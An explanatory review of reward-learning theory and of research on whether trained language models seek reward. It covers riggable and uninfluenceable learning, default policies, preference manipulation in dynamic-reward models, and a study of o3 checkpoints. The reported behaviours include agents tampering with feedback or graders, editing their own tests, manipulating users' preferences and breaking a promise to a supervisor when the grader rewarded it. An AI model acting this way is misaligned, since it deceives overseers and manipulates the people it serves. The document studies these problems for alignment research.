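Suppose the default policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates reward functions can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that favours diamonds. It therefore collects diamonds without needing to visit the user first.

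### Indifference methods

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) places this construction in a larger family of indifference methods, which change an agent's rewards so that it is indifferent to some event, such as people switching it off or changing its goal. These changes are simple enough to apply to a reward function that nobody fully understands, and they should keep working however capable the agent becomes.

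Their example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it judges to be 18 or over, and it can ask for ID. A person then checks a random 1% of the guests and corrects any mistakes. Later the robot works at the bar, where its reward depends on serving people who have wristbands. So at the door it gives everyone a wristband, in order to serve more drinks later.

One solution is to replace "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". The robot can't affect whether this is true. Always checking ID would be a poor policy because it bothers every guest, but the robot doesn't have to follow it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot will give wristbands and drinks to exactly the guests it believes are old enough.

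They warn that this method is no use if people are meant to control the agent through what they actually do. For that they propose a "causal counterfactual". The robot at the bar now earns reward only for guests whom a person has checked. It is rewarded for serving those with a valid ID and for refusing the others. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't help, because the person removes the wrong ones from the guests they check. The robot still serves anyone with a wristband, since every checked guest who has one is an adult. The real wristband thus controls what the robot does, but the robot has no reason to tamper with it.

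Another method makes an agent act as if an event X will never happen. If the agent gets a constant reward c whenever X happens, and R otherwise, its expected reward is

P(X) × c + P(not X) × E[R | not X, π]

where π is again the agent's own policy. If no policy can change P(X), the agent will choose whatever policy is best when X doesn't happen. With "nobody checks this guest's ID" as X, the robot behaves as if a person were going to check everyone.

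The last method gives the robot a compensating reward, like those Armstrong proposed in 2015, when it moves from the door to the bar. This reward cancels whatever the robot would gain from handing out extra wristbands, so the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. But the robot would lose nothing by deleting the compensating reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the reward slightly larger, to give the robot a reason to keep it.

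Hudson's corrigibility transformation is a similar approach. It rewards an action according to the value the action would have if the agent refused all requests, so the hypothetical changes the agent's own response rather than what people tell it.

### Choosing the default policy

The construction doesn't specify which default policy to use, and a bad choice makes the learning useless. In the parents gridworld, an agent that has asked nobody considers R_B and R_D equally likely. If the default is never to ask, η_π gives each of them probability ½ in every environment, and the agent never learns anything. If the default were to fill in the residents' web form, the learning process would be just as uninfluenceable, but the AI running the city would get a reward function that rewards everything it does.

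Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't make up for an uninformative default policy by asking its own questions. What it learns depends on whether the default policy would have reached situations that produce the right data. For the default, they suggest a policy that seeks knowledge for its own sake, or a random one. They also recommend decoupled data, so that a few hypothetical observations can teach the agent about many real situations.

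*Stratified learning and action*, another of Armstrong's posts, suggests a default policy that does nothing but study human values. The agent then acts on the values it would have learned under that policy, so it doesn't have to trade off learning against acting. The default policy can even be terrible, such as taking people apart to see what they prefer. If people's preferences clearly rule this out, the agent won't do it, and will instead try to deduce what it would have learned that way.

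That reply addresses the harm the default policy would do, but not the quality of the answers it would get. If it questioned people obsessively, they would be exhausted, and the real agent would rely on their answers. A designer therefore needs a default that asks enough to be useful without putting much pressure on the people it asks.

Doing nothing exerts the least pressure, but it isn't neutral. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a toy example in which an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, but once converted he would want to see them all the time. If the AI does nothing, he goes back to his original views, so a do-nothing default favours those views and the AI leaves him alone. That seems right for Bob, but the paper points out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story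 with the same mathematical structure, and a do-nothing default would rule it out there too.

Using the reward function the agent would have learned by doing nothing also protects people only from the agent's own influence. If an advertiser would have changed what people put in the envelope, the agent will follow the changed version.

The choice of default policy matters more for some values than for others. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. Armstrong replied that narrow values are the same in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious ones depend on the details. The reader doubted that people have ambitious values detailed enough for an agent to discover, and thought they would emerge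 only from a long process of reflection. If we trusted such a process, we could just ask it what the AI should do. Another commenter argued that the values are already implicit in how people's brains work. If the first reader is right, the default policy partly determines what people's long-term values are.

A designer may also have to define words like "ask" and "parent" before using them in a default policy, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave open. They avoided it in their gridworld because the default was "east, east, east", which leads to the mother's square. A default can always be written as a list of movements or a program, without mentioning parents. But outside a gridworld, three steps east will reach the mother only if she is standing there, so a default meant to find her anywhere needs a program that can recognise her.

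### Corrections that the default would not have prompted

Suppose a cleaning robot's default policy is to stand still. Instead, it throws out a box of old letters, and its user adds "keep old letters" to its instructions. If the robot had stood still, the user would not have thought to mention letters, so the hypothetical instructions don't include the new rule, and the robot may go on throwing letters away. Everitt and colleagues accept that the agent may ignore a real update for this reason.

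The agent does take account of changes that would have happened anyway. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences only once, at the start, so it may keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts even if the user would have come to question them. A chatbot with a do-nothing default would follow the user's change of mind if it would have happened without the chatbot.

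Armstrong looked for a way to include corrections that people make because the AI behaves badly. Adding a node for people's underlying personalities, which the AI doesn't affect, didn't help because the AI's goal would still depend only on what those people would have chosen if it had done nothing. Armstrong concluded that a causal graph alone probably can't distinguish people learning from an AI from an AI manipulating people, because in both cases an arrow runs from the AI's actions to what people want. A commenter proposed that an AI is helping people learn if it brings them sooner to the conclusion they would have reached without it. The commenter admitted that this treats only the AI's influence on people as undesirable, not anyone else's. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter recognised that Armstrong had in mind people learning something from the AI that changes their conclusion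 for the better, but wasn't sure that this was desirable.

The same difficulty applies to the default policy itself. People who discover that they chose a bad one will want to replace it, but they might never have made that discovery under the default policy. Everitt and Hutter see an advantage in the agent's objective staying the same over time, because the agent can then safely protect it from damage, but this stability is a problem if the default policy is bad.

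Designers can get round this by choosing a default policy that gives people a chance to make corrections, such as going to the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. They can also use the causal counterfactual, which responds to real events, or have the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it doesn't resist when people replace the process. Everitt and colleagues suggest this last approach for direct learners too. Counterfactual learning adds these complications, but it lets the agent prepare for several reward functions it might turn out to have. Everitt and colleagues think this may make it more careful about side effects than a current-reward agent that ignores future changes.

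### Estimating a world that the agent never sees

Everitt and colleagues argue that a counterfactual agent, unlike a direct learner, doesn't need its designer to specify the link between people's wishes and their answers. The agent has to predict how its reward function would have changed, and it can estimate this from observed changes in reward functions if the causes of those changes are learnable, stable and the same in both copies of the world.

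The factory robot's naive predictor gives paper clips a probability of 0.9 after the answer "paper clips", so the robot expected 8.64 from the leading question and 7.2 from the neutral one. Suppose we keep this predictor but make the neutral question the default. If the robot asks the neutral question, it hears the same answer it would have heard under the default, and still expects 7.2. If it asks the leading question and hears "paper clips", the probability that the user would have said the same to the neutral question rises from 0.5 to just 0.54, assuming that only the user's wishes connect the two answers. The robot therefore expects only about 5.3 from the leading question, so it asks the neutral one.

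The designer no longer has to model how people respond to leading questions, but the naive predictor still contains an assumption about what answers to the neutral question mean. If that assumption is wrong, the robot will learn the wrong reward function in both copies of the world.

The 0.54 also depends on how each user's two answers are related. If the robot asks each user only one question, it can learn that 90% say "paper clips" to the leading question and 50% to the neutral one. Those percentages are compatible with any probability from 0.44 to 0.56. The range is narrow here, but it can be much wider. After hearing "banker" from the father, Ann is certain that the mother would have said it too, while Ben gives this a probability of ½. Observing any number of children who each ask one parent could not show whether Ann or Ben is right. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles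 and Latent Variables* (2016) gives a general example in which the answer to a counterfactual question depends on a quantity that neither observation nor randomised trials can reveal.

Armstrong's 2018 paper on POMDPs suggests using several agents to find this out. Agents that share one world and pool their observations can distinguish worlds that look the same to a single agent. For example, if a brother asks the father and a sister asks the mother in many families, their combined reports will show how often parents agree. An agent can also avoid the problem by following the default policy until it has the data it needs. Neither solution works if the default is that nobody switched the agent on. Comparing towns with and without the AI would show its average effect on what people want, but not what people in a particular town would have wanted without it.

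The calculation can also require a lot of compute. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent has to simulate the data the default policy would have produced, train the reward predictor on them, and in principle repeat this at every step. A twin network can also represent only one alternative world, as *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) points out, so comparing several default policies at once requires a larger graph with a copy for each.

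Finally, we have to specify which circumstances the two copies share. Suppose again that the mother tosses a coin to decide her answer. If the copies share the toss, a child who asks her learns what the default policy would have learned. If each copy has its own toss, a child who hears "banker" still gives R_B a probability of ½, despite having done exactly what the default policy would do. Treating the environments as deterministic avoids this problem.

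Other cases have no such technical solution. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) considers a claim against tobacco companies for the extra health costs they caused by hiding what they knew. If the companies had published it, some people would have given up smoking and lived longer. Yet the claim seems to require comparing the real world with one where people are healthier but live only as long as they really did. Similarly, if a counterfactual agent's work has led some people to move away and others to arrive, its designer must decide whose wishes belong in the hypothetical envelope.

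## Do the formalisations agree on what counts as influence?

Researchers use the word "influence" for several different things. A direct learner can't change the reward function that scores it. Ben can change his, but can't make either career more likely. A current-reward agent that plans as if its reward function will never change can do both, but it gains nothing by doing so. These cases correspond to three tests:

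- The path test: no causal path leads from the policy to the reward function. Learning that passes is uninfluenceable.
- The average test: no policy changes the expected value of the reward function. Learning that passes is unriggable.
- The motive test: the agent would gain nothing by changing the reward function.

An agent that passes the path test also passes the other two, because it can't change the reward function at all. But an agent can pass either the average test or the motive test and fail the other, as earlier examples show.

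| Case | Path test | Average test | Motive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, whose parents always agree | passes | passes | passes |
| Ben, who thinks his parents might disagree | fails | passes | passes |
| The chess player who can swap reward functions | fails | passes | fails |
| The current-reward agent that ignores future changes | fails | fails | passes |
| The child who knows that the parents disagree | fails | fails | fails |

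Ben passes the motive test because he expects 5.5 whichever parent he asks. The chess player fails it because it gains from changing the reward function, even though the change cancels out on average. Suppose it has swapped the reward functions and lost on purpose as white, for a reward of 1. Without the swap, its reward function would have given the same lost game 0.

Some of the main papers treat the tests as more alike than they are. Everitt and colleagues call learning "uninfluenceable" if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable". Everitt and colleagues present such learning as a way to prevent an instrumental goal of tampering with the reward function, but the chess swap is a counterexample. Their conclusions about direct and counterfactual learning still hold, because both designs pass the stricter path test. Armstrong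 and colleagues describe riggable learning as akin to an incentive to tamper with feedback, but the current-reward agent in the table is riggable and has no such incentive.

### Translating between the graphs

The papers also use different graphs. In the history graph, the agent receives a single observation at each step, and the learning process ρ can use everything in the history. The influence diagrams for reward learning split each observation into a state, S_t, and data, D_t. The reward function scores the states, and the data show which reward function to use.

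In 2020, Armstrong worked out how to translate one into the other. The first step is to let R score partial histories and let ρ give probabilities after partial histories, because the influence diagrams have a reward at every step. The next is to split the observations into states and data. The parts then correspond as follows:

| History and environment graphs | Influence diagrams |
|---|---|
| The learning process, ρ | The rule that estimates R from the data, P(R \| D₁, …, D_t) |
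| The environment, μ | The environment together with the user's reward function, R_* |
| If learning is uninfluenceable: μ together with η | The environment together with R_* |

The user's reward function belongs with the environment because, as in direct learning, the agent encounters it only through its effect on the data.

In the last row, the pairs match but their individual members do not, because μ in the environment graph contains more than the environment in the influence diagram, and η contains less than R_*. For the robot that makes paper clips or pencils, R_* in the influence diagram might be "the user wants paper clips", and the environment determines how users with each wish answer each question. In the environment graph, μ includes both the user's wish and the way users answer, while η is just the rule "the right reward function is the one the user wants". The designer can write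 η down in advance, while the robot has to find out R_*, so matching η with R_* would wrongly imply that the designer has to know what the user wants.

The translation is limited because a learning process ρ can use the agent's own actions and the states as evidence about R, while the influence diagrams allow only the data as evidence. The translation also preserves the causal relationships but not what the agent maximises, so it carries over the path test and the average test but not the motive test. For example, a standard agent and a current-reward agent can have the same environment and the same causes acting on their reward functions, and differ only in whether they gain by interfering with those functions.

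### Scoring the future with present or future data

Everitt and Hutter had already compared several objectives for one learning component in 2018. Their agent plans at time t by simulating the future up to some later time k. A reward predictor, RP, then scores the simulated actions and observations, x₁…x_k, using data from the user. The stationary reward function uses only the data received before time t:

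R_stat = RP(x₁…x_k | d₁…d_{t−1})

The dynamic reward function also uses the data that the agent expects to receive:

R_dyn = RP(x₁…x_k | d₁…d_{t−1}, d_t…d_k)

(Their third objective is the counterfactual construction.)

The factory robot with the naive predictor, for which the right product was worth 10 (paper clips) or 6 (pencils), shows how much this choice matters. With a stationary reward function, the robot can either ignore the effect of the user's answer on what it will make or take that effect into account. Its expected rewards are:

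| Question | Stationary, ignoring the effect | Stationary, foreseeing the effect | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| Neutral | 5 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Leading | 5 | 4.8 | **8.64** |

The robot in the first column plans to make paper clips whatever it hears, and it currently gives them a probability of ½. It has no reason to ask either the leading question or the neutral one. The robot in the second column knows that the answer "pencils" would make it produce pencils, which are worth only 3 under its present beliefs, so it prefers not to ask. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might cut off the data by incapacitating the people who provide them. They therefore recommend the stationary function only for agents that ignore future changes.

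Even then, the agent may keep abandoning its plans. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person who makes dental appointments and always cancels them at the last moment because something else seems more pressing. The agent also can't anticipate being corrected. Suppose it has worked out that people object to stealing, but its reward predictor hasn't learned this yet. An agent with a stationary function may steal until somebody corrects the predictor, while one with a dynamic function may never start because it expects the correction.

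Even with a stationary function, an agent can also get its reward signal stuck at a high value by accident, and it may then learn to repeat whatever it did.

A stationary function passes the motive test if the agent ignores future changes, but fails the path and average tests because a leading question still changes what the robot will value later. A dynamic function fails all three tests with a naive predictor, but passes them all if the predictor shares the agent's beliefs about how users answer, because the same formula then describes a direct learner.

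### When the person's own reward function changes

All of these designs assume that there is one right reward function to find. Everitt and colleagues say that they assume a single intended task for simplicity. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops this assumption. Its model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
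- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the AI's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′ after the AI takes action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action a appears in T, so the AI can change θ and with it the person's reward function. The reward function for any θ can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a person who is calm now can have a view about what should happen when they are angry.

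The paper's main example is Bob, whom the AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist or, by doing nothing, return to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best under both functions, so the designer has to decide which scores count. The paper compares eight objectives. To see how they differ, suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts three times. The table below gives the total score if the AI does nothing each time and if it shows him conspiracy theories each time.

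| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Do nothing | Show theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | **100** |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | **300** |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | **30** | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been by then without the AI | **30** | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but the AI may not change how his views develop | **30** | not allowed |
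| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | **10** | −100 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer chooses | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob; none may do worse than if the AI did nothing | **allowed** | not allowed |

The real-time and final objectives reward converting Bob. Under real-time reward, the AI accepts a loss of 100 at the first step because Bob gives it 100 at every later step. Under final reward, the AI benefits from converting him even if it acts only once, because the converted Bob evaluates the conversion.

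The paper argues that some existing systems resemble these two objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time gets each click from the user as they are at that moment, which is close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is close to final reward and may encourage flattery. The paper acknowledges that these comparisons depend on simplifying how such systems work.

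The real-time objective also leads to a failure that Armstrong and colleagues found in riggable learning. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing scores 5 under a person's original reward function and influencing them scores 0. Under the influenced function, the scores are 25 and 20, so doing nothing is better by 5 under both. But over three steps, doing nothing earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore acts against both reward functions to be scored by the one that gives higher numbers, much as the child gave up reward to hear "banker".

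### Changing people without meaning to

Initial reward doesn't always remove the problem. The AI can't change what Bob wanted at the start, but if he starts in the influenced state, the AI will keep him there. The paper calls this reward lock-in.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial reward function can also lead it to change what that person wants. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he knows it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries. An AI that maximises his initial reward function urges him into poetry, and it keeps urging him on after he becomes unhappy and no longer wants to be a poet. Natural shifts reward, which resembles the counterfactual construction with a default policy of doing nothing, has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. The AI in this example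 can't affect the reward function used to score it, but it still changes what Derek wants.

The motive test doesn't count this as a problem if the change in Derek's wishes is only a side effect of getting him to write poems. The paper deliberately uses a broader definition. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy leads to different probabilities for the person's future reward functions than doing nothing would. An AI rewarded only for acting at random has no interest in anyone's preferences, but its behaviour may change them anyway, and the broader definition counts this as an incentive for influence. By the same standard, the current-reward agent that walks across its user's square has an incentive to change its reward function, although it gains nothing from the change.

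The paper also calls a person's reward function "uninfluenceable", in a third sense, if the probabilities for its whole sequence of changes are the same under every policy as they would be if the agent did nothing. This is stricter than the average test because it fixes the probability of each reward function, not just the average. But it doesn't restrict which reward function goes with which situation, so the chess swap still passes.

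### Planning less far ahead

A designer might try to prevent influence by having the AI plan over fewer steps. This works with Bob, because under real-time reward, converting him is worthwhile only over three or more steps. The paper proves a more general result for cases with two reward functions, deterministic changes, and no way to switch back. If the AI can get a higher average real-time reward after the switch than it ever could without switching, it will influence the person once it plans far enough ahead.

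But short horizons can encourage influence too. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later makes users trust the recommendations less. An AI that plans one step ahead accounts only for the click, while one that plans further ahead also accounts for the loss of trust. The paper reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could make it worthwhile to get users addicted, so no single horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

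The most cautious objective is ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every reward function the person might have scores it at least as high as doing nothing. It then picks an allowed policy that the AI can't improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. It never compares scores between reward functions, so it doesn't need to put bankers' and doctors' rewards on the same scale. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rank staying undecided last, so the AI may encourage either career. But for Bob and Derek, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

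None of the eight objectives avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution, so the paper concludes that designers will have to either add value only where every version of a person agrees or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The paper is cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people help friends whose wishes change.

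### Why the environment does not settle the question

Suppose the AI knows everything about Bob, including how he would respond to anything it might show him. Then only one environment is possible, and η must assign it a reward function. The designer could choose natural Bob's function, influenced Bob's function, or an even mixture of the two. Each choice makes the learning uninfluenceable, and no further fact about Bob would show which one is right.

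In the factory, the designer could avoid this choice by using the rule "the right reward function is the one the user wants". This rule works when the user wants something definite before the robot does anything. But what Bob wants depends on what the AI does, so the rule does not pick out a single reward function in his case.

The paper's other story strengthens this point. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, being left alone is worth 10 to her and a nudge is worth −100. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired, so being left alone is worth −100 and a nudge is worth 100. The story has the same mathematical structure and numbers as Bob's, yet many people would side with the natural Bob and the energetic Diana. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure can't give both of these answers,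 because it must treat the two cases the same way.

One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's. According to the paper, the argument does depend partly on this omission, but designers probably could not include every morally relevant detail in a system that deals with many kinds of influence. A social media feed, for instance, affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

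### What a defender of a fixed standard can reply

Defenders of a single reward function can cite a theorem in the same paper. Once the designer chooses one of the objectives, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function will produce the same behaviour as that objective. In the proof, the state includes the whole history, and the only reward comes at the end and equals the value the objective assigns to that history. Armstrong and colleagues already define reward functions over complete histories, so their framework can represent a person whose wishes change.

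This reply works formally, but it weakens the path test's guarantee. Real-time reward also becomes a fixed function of the history, which an AI maximising it can't change. The AI therefore passes the path test while turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Whether it is influencing "the reward function" depends on whether we mean the rule that scores histories or the wishes of the person in those histories. A designer who wants to protect people's wishes has to apply the tests to those wishes as well.

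A defender could also argue that Bob has a true reward function covering all his possible states, and that we just don't know what it is. The paper replies that finding it would require either a perfect model of human bias or feedback from people in an ideal condition, such as fully informed, impartial and calm. Neither seems attainable. But uncertainty about a fact doesn't show that there is no fact, and direct learning exists to handle such uncertainty. The defender's harder problem is specifying the likelihood, which must now relate the wishes of both the natural and the influenced Bob to his true reward function, so the designer must still judge which Bob to trust.

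A defender of the counterfactual construction can say that it needs no judgement about which Bob is better. But a designer who doesn't want to leave Diana on the couch has to make a value judgement when choosing the default policy, for example by replacing the do-nothing default with one that gets her to exercise and then asks what she wants. The defender can accept that, since the construction is meant to stop the agent from choosing its own goal, and somebody still has to choose one. This seems a good answer for Bob and Diana, but it doesn't help Derek, because the AI can still change his wishes while following a standard it can't affect.

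### When asking changes the answer

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the dynamic-reward model. They argue that people often form preferences through interaction, including when they are asked what they prefer. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate, even though the two rates give the same information. People also come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly if they were unsure beforehand.

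If this is right, even a neutral question can change the reward function it is about. A mother who has never thought about her child's career may form an opinion only when the child asks. The graph then needs an arrow from the question to her wishes, and the learning process fails the path test if her wishes at the end define the reward function. Not asking isn't neutral either, because she may then never form an opinion.

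The effect of describing a treatment differently is weaker evidence for this conclusion than lasting changes after a choice. People's wishes may be fixed and only their answers unreliable, in which case the designer can account for the unreliability in the likelihood. Lasting changes are harder to explain this way because the person's later evaluations change too.

Kanwal and Tran don't consider influence on preferences bad in itself. Schools teach fairness, for example, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They therefore treat alignment as governing how preferences change over time. They want those changes to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection, and they want the process to empower people under uncertainty. These conditions would support helping Diana. But once converted, Bob might sincerely endorse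 his conversion, so his approval can't protect him. The condition against manipulation would have to protect him, and applying it requires judging which influence is legitimate.

### The formalisations compared

In this table, "all three" means that the agent's learning passes the path, average and motive tests for the reward function in the second column.

| Formalisation | What the reward function depends on | Tests passed | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
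|---|---|---|---|---|
| History graph with any ρ | The complete history | None guaranteed | The agent knows the graph and its probabilities | Whether the agent is discovering anything |
| Unriggable learning | The complete history, with a fixed expected average | Average | The agent predicts its observations correctly | Which reward function goes with which situation |
| Environment graph | The environment, through η | All three | An accurate prior and a well-chosen η | Manipulation that doesn't change the reward function |
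| Stationary reward function, ignoring future changes | Data received so far | Motive | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and doesn't reward its own survival | A reason to learn; accidental changes |
| Dynamic reward function with a naive predictor | Past and future data | None guaranteed | The predictor interprets all data correctly | The agent's effect on the data |
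| Direct learning | What the user wants | All three | One fixed intended reward function and a correct likelihood | Changes in what the user wants |
| Counterfactual learning | What the agent would have learned under a default policy | All three | A good default policy and a way to estimate its results | Corrections that the default would not have prompted |
| Dynamic-reward decision process | The person's cognitive state, which the AI can change | Depends on the objective | Known reward functions, known rules for how they change, and a do-nothing policy | Which objective is right |

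## Do trained models try to influence what rewards them?

All of these formalisations describe an agent that knows the causal graph and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their policies through training instead. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model or a set of automatic tests. The policy is the behaviour the weights produce, and a model can go through training without knowing that a grader exists.

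We can still apply the path test to a training method by checking what the model's behaviour affects. The motive test is harder to apply, because a trained model may not be trying to maximise its reward.

### Where training opens a path

Developers often use people's ratings of a model's answers to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a new answer. If they freeze the reward model before training the language model with it, no causal path leads from the language model's policy to the reward function. The language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, but it can't change how the reward model rates them.

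If developers keep collecting ratings and updating the reward model during training, a path opens:

policy → answers → people's ratings → reward model → later rewards

This is the history graph, where ρ is the developers' procedure for fitting the reward model. But training algorithms usually credit an answer only with rewards from the same episode, meaning the same task or conversation, so an answer gets no extra reward for making next week's reward model give higher scores. A model could still use this path if it reasoned about its own training. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a list of the company's papers, includes an October 2026 report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training shape its future behaviour.

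A model has the most direct influence over how it is rewarded when it can affect its grader during a task. A coding model might be able to edit the tests that will score its code, or a chatbot might change a user's mind before the user rates the conversation. The action and the reward then belong to the same episode, so training directly strengthens any action that changes the grader so that it gives higher scores.

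| Training method | Path from policy to reward function | Does training credit the model for using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted first, then frozen | None | There is nothing to use |
| Reward model updated during training | Through people's ratings, into later episodes | Not directly |
| Grader within reach during the task | Through the model's actions, within the episode | Yes |

### Does a rewarded model seek reward?

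Reinforcement learning can strengthen an action that changes the grader even if the model has no representation of why the action raises reward. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect trained models to aim at reward. On this view, reward is just the number the algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations came before it. A model rewarded for solving coding problems may acquire the goal of solving them, or just good coding habits, without acquiring the goal of getting reward.

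Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. Agents that maximise V are reward optimizers by construction, so if Turner is right, much of the theory describes a kind of agent that training need not produce.

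In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without using a model of the world to plan. But a simple training algorithm can produce a model that does plan. A language model that has read about how developers train language models can work out what a grader probably wants. If acting on that guess raises its reward, training will strengthen the habit. Turner's argument therefore shows that trained models won't inevitably seek reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will.

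Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, draw a causal graph of what makes a way of thinking more or less likely to survive training. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A way of thinking can survive because it leads to reward, whether or not it aims at reward.

A model's motives are hard to infer from its behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles because this scored well. It got reward in a way its designers didn't intend, but it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a coding model that seeks reward might behave as intended only because it expects a grader to catch it if it cheats.

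### When reward-seeking should spread

A habit that works in one kind of task gets stronger only when that kind comes up, while the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it can help in every kind. If developers divide 1,000 training steps equally among ten kinds of task, the specialised habit gets 100 chances to earn reward and the general strategy gets 1,000. With a hundred kinds of task, the specialised habit gets only ten chances.

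*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it against real training. If variety favours reward-seeking in real training as it does in the toy model, Turner's objection is weaker for models trained on a wide range of tasks than for a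 program trained only to race boats.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs so that what it believed the grader rewarded differed from what it believed the developers intended.

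They wrote two versions of a set of thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained a separate copy of the model to predict the text of each version. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. The other version reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

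If R(G, U) is how often a copy uses comprehensions when it believes that the grader prefers G and users prefer U, the measure is

R(comprehensions, loops) − R(loops, comprehensions)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. The experiment is an intervention in the causal sense, since it sets the model's belief about the grader and measures what changes as a result.

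The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials, models that learned only what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that writes comprehensions because it thinks users share the grader's preference is still trying to serve users. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test.

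To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three harder sets of tasks, it rated the user-pleasing version as slightly favoring the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that version.

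They then applied the method to four saved copies, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

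Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

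The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before it had read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards task completion did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well, even when it noted the conflict with its developers' wishes in its written reasoning.

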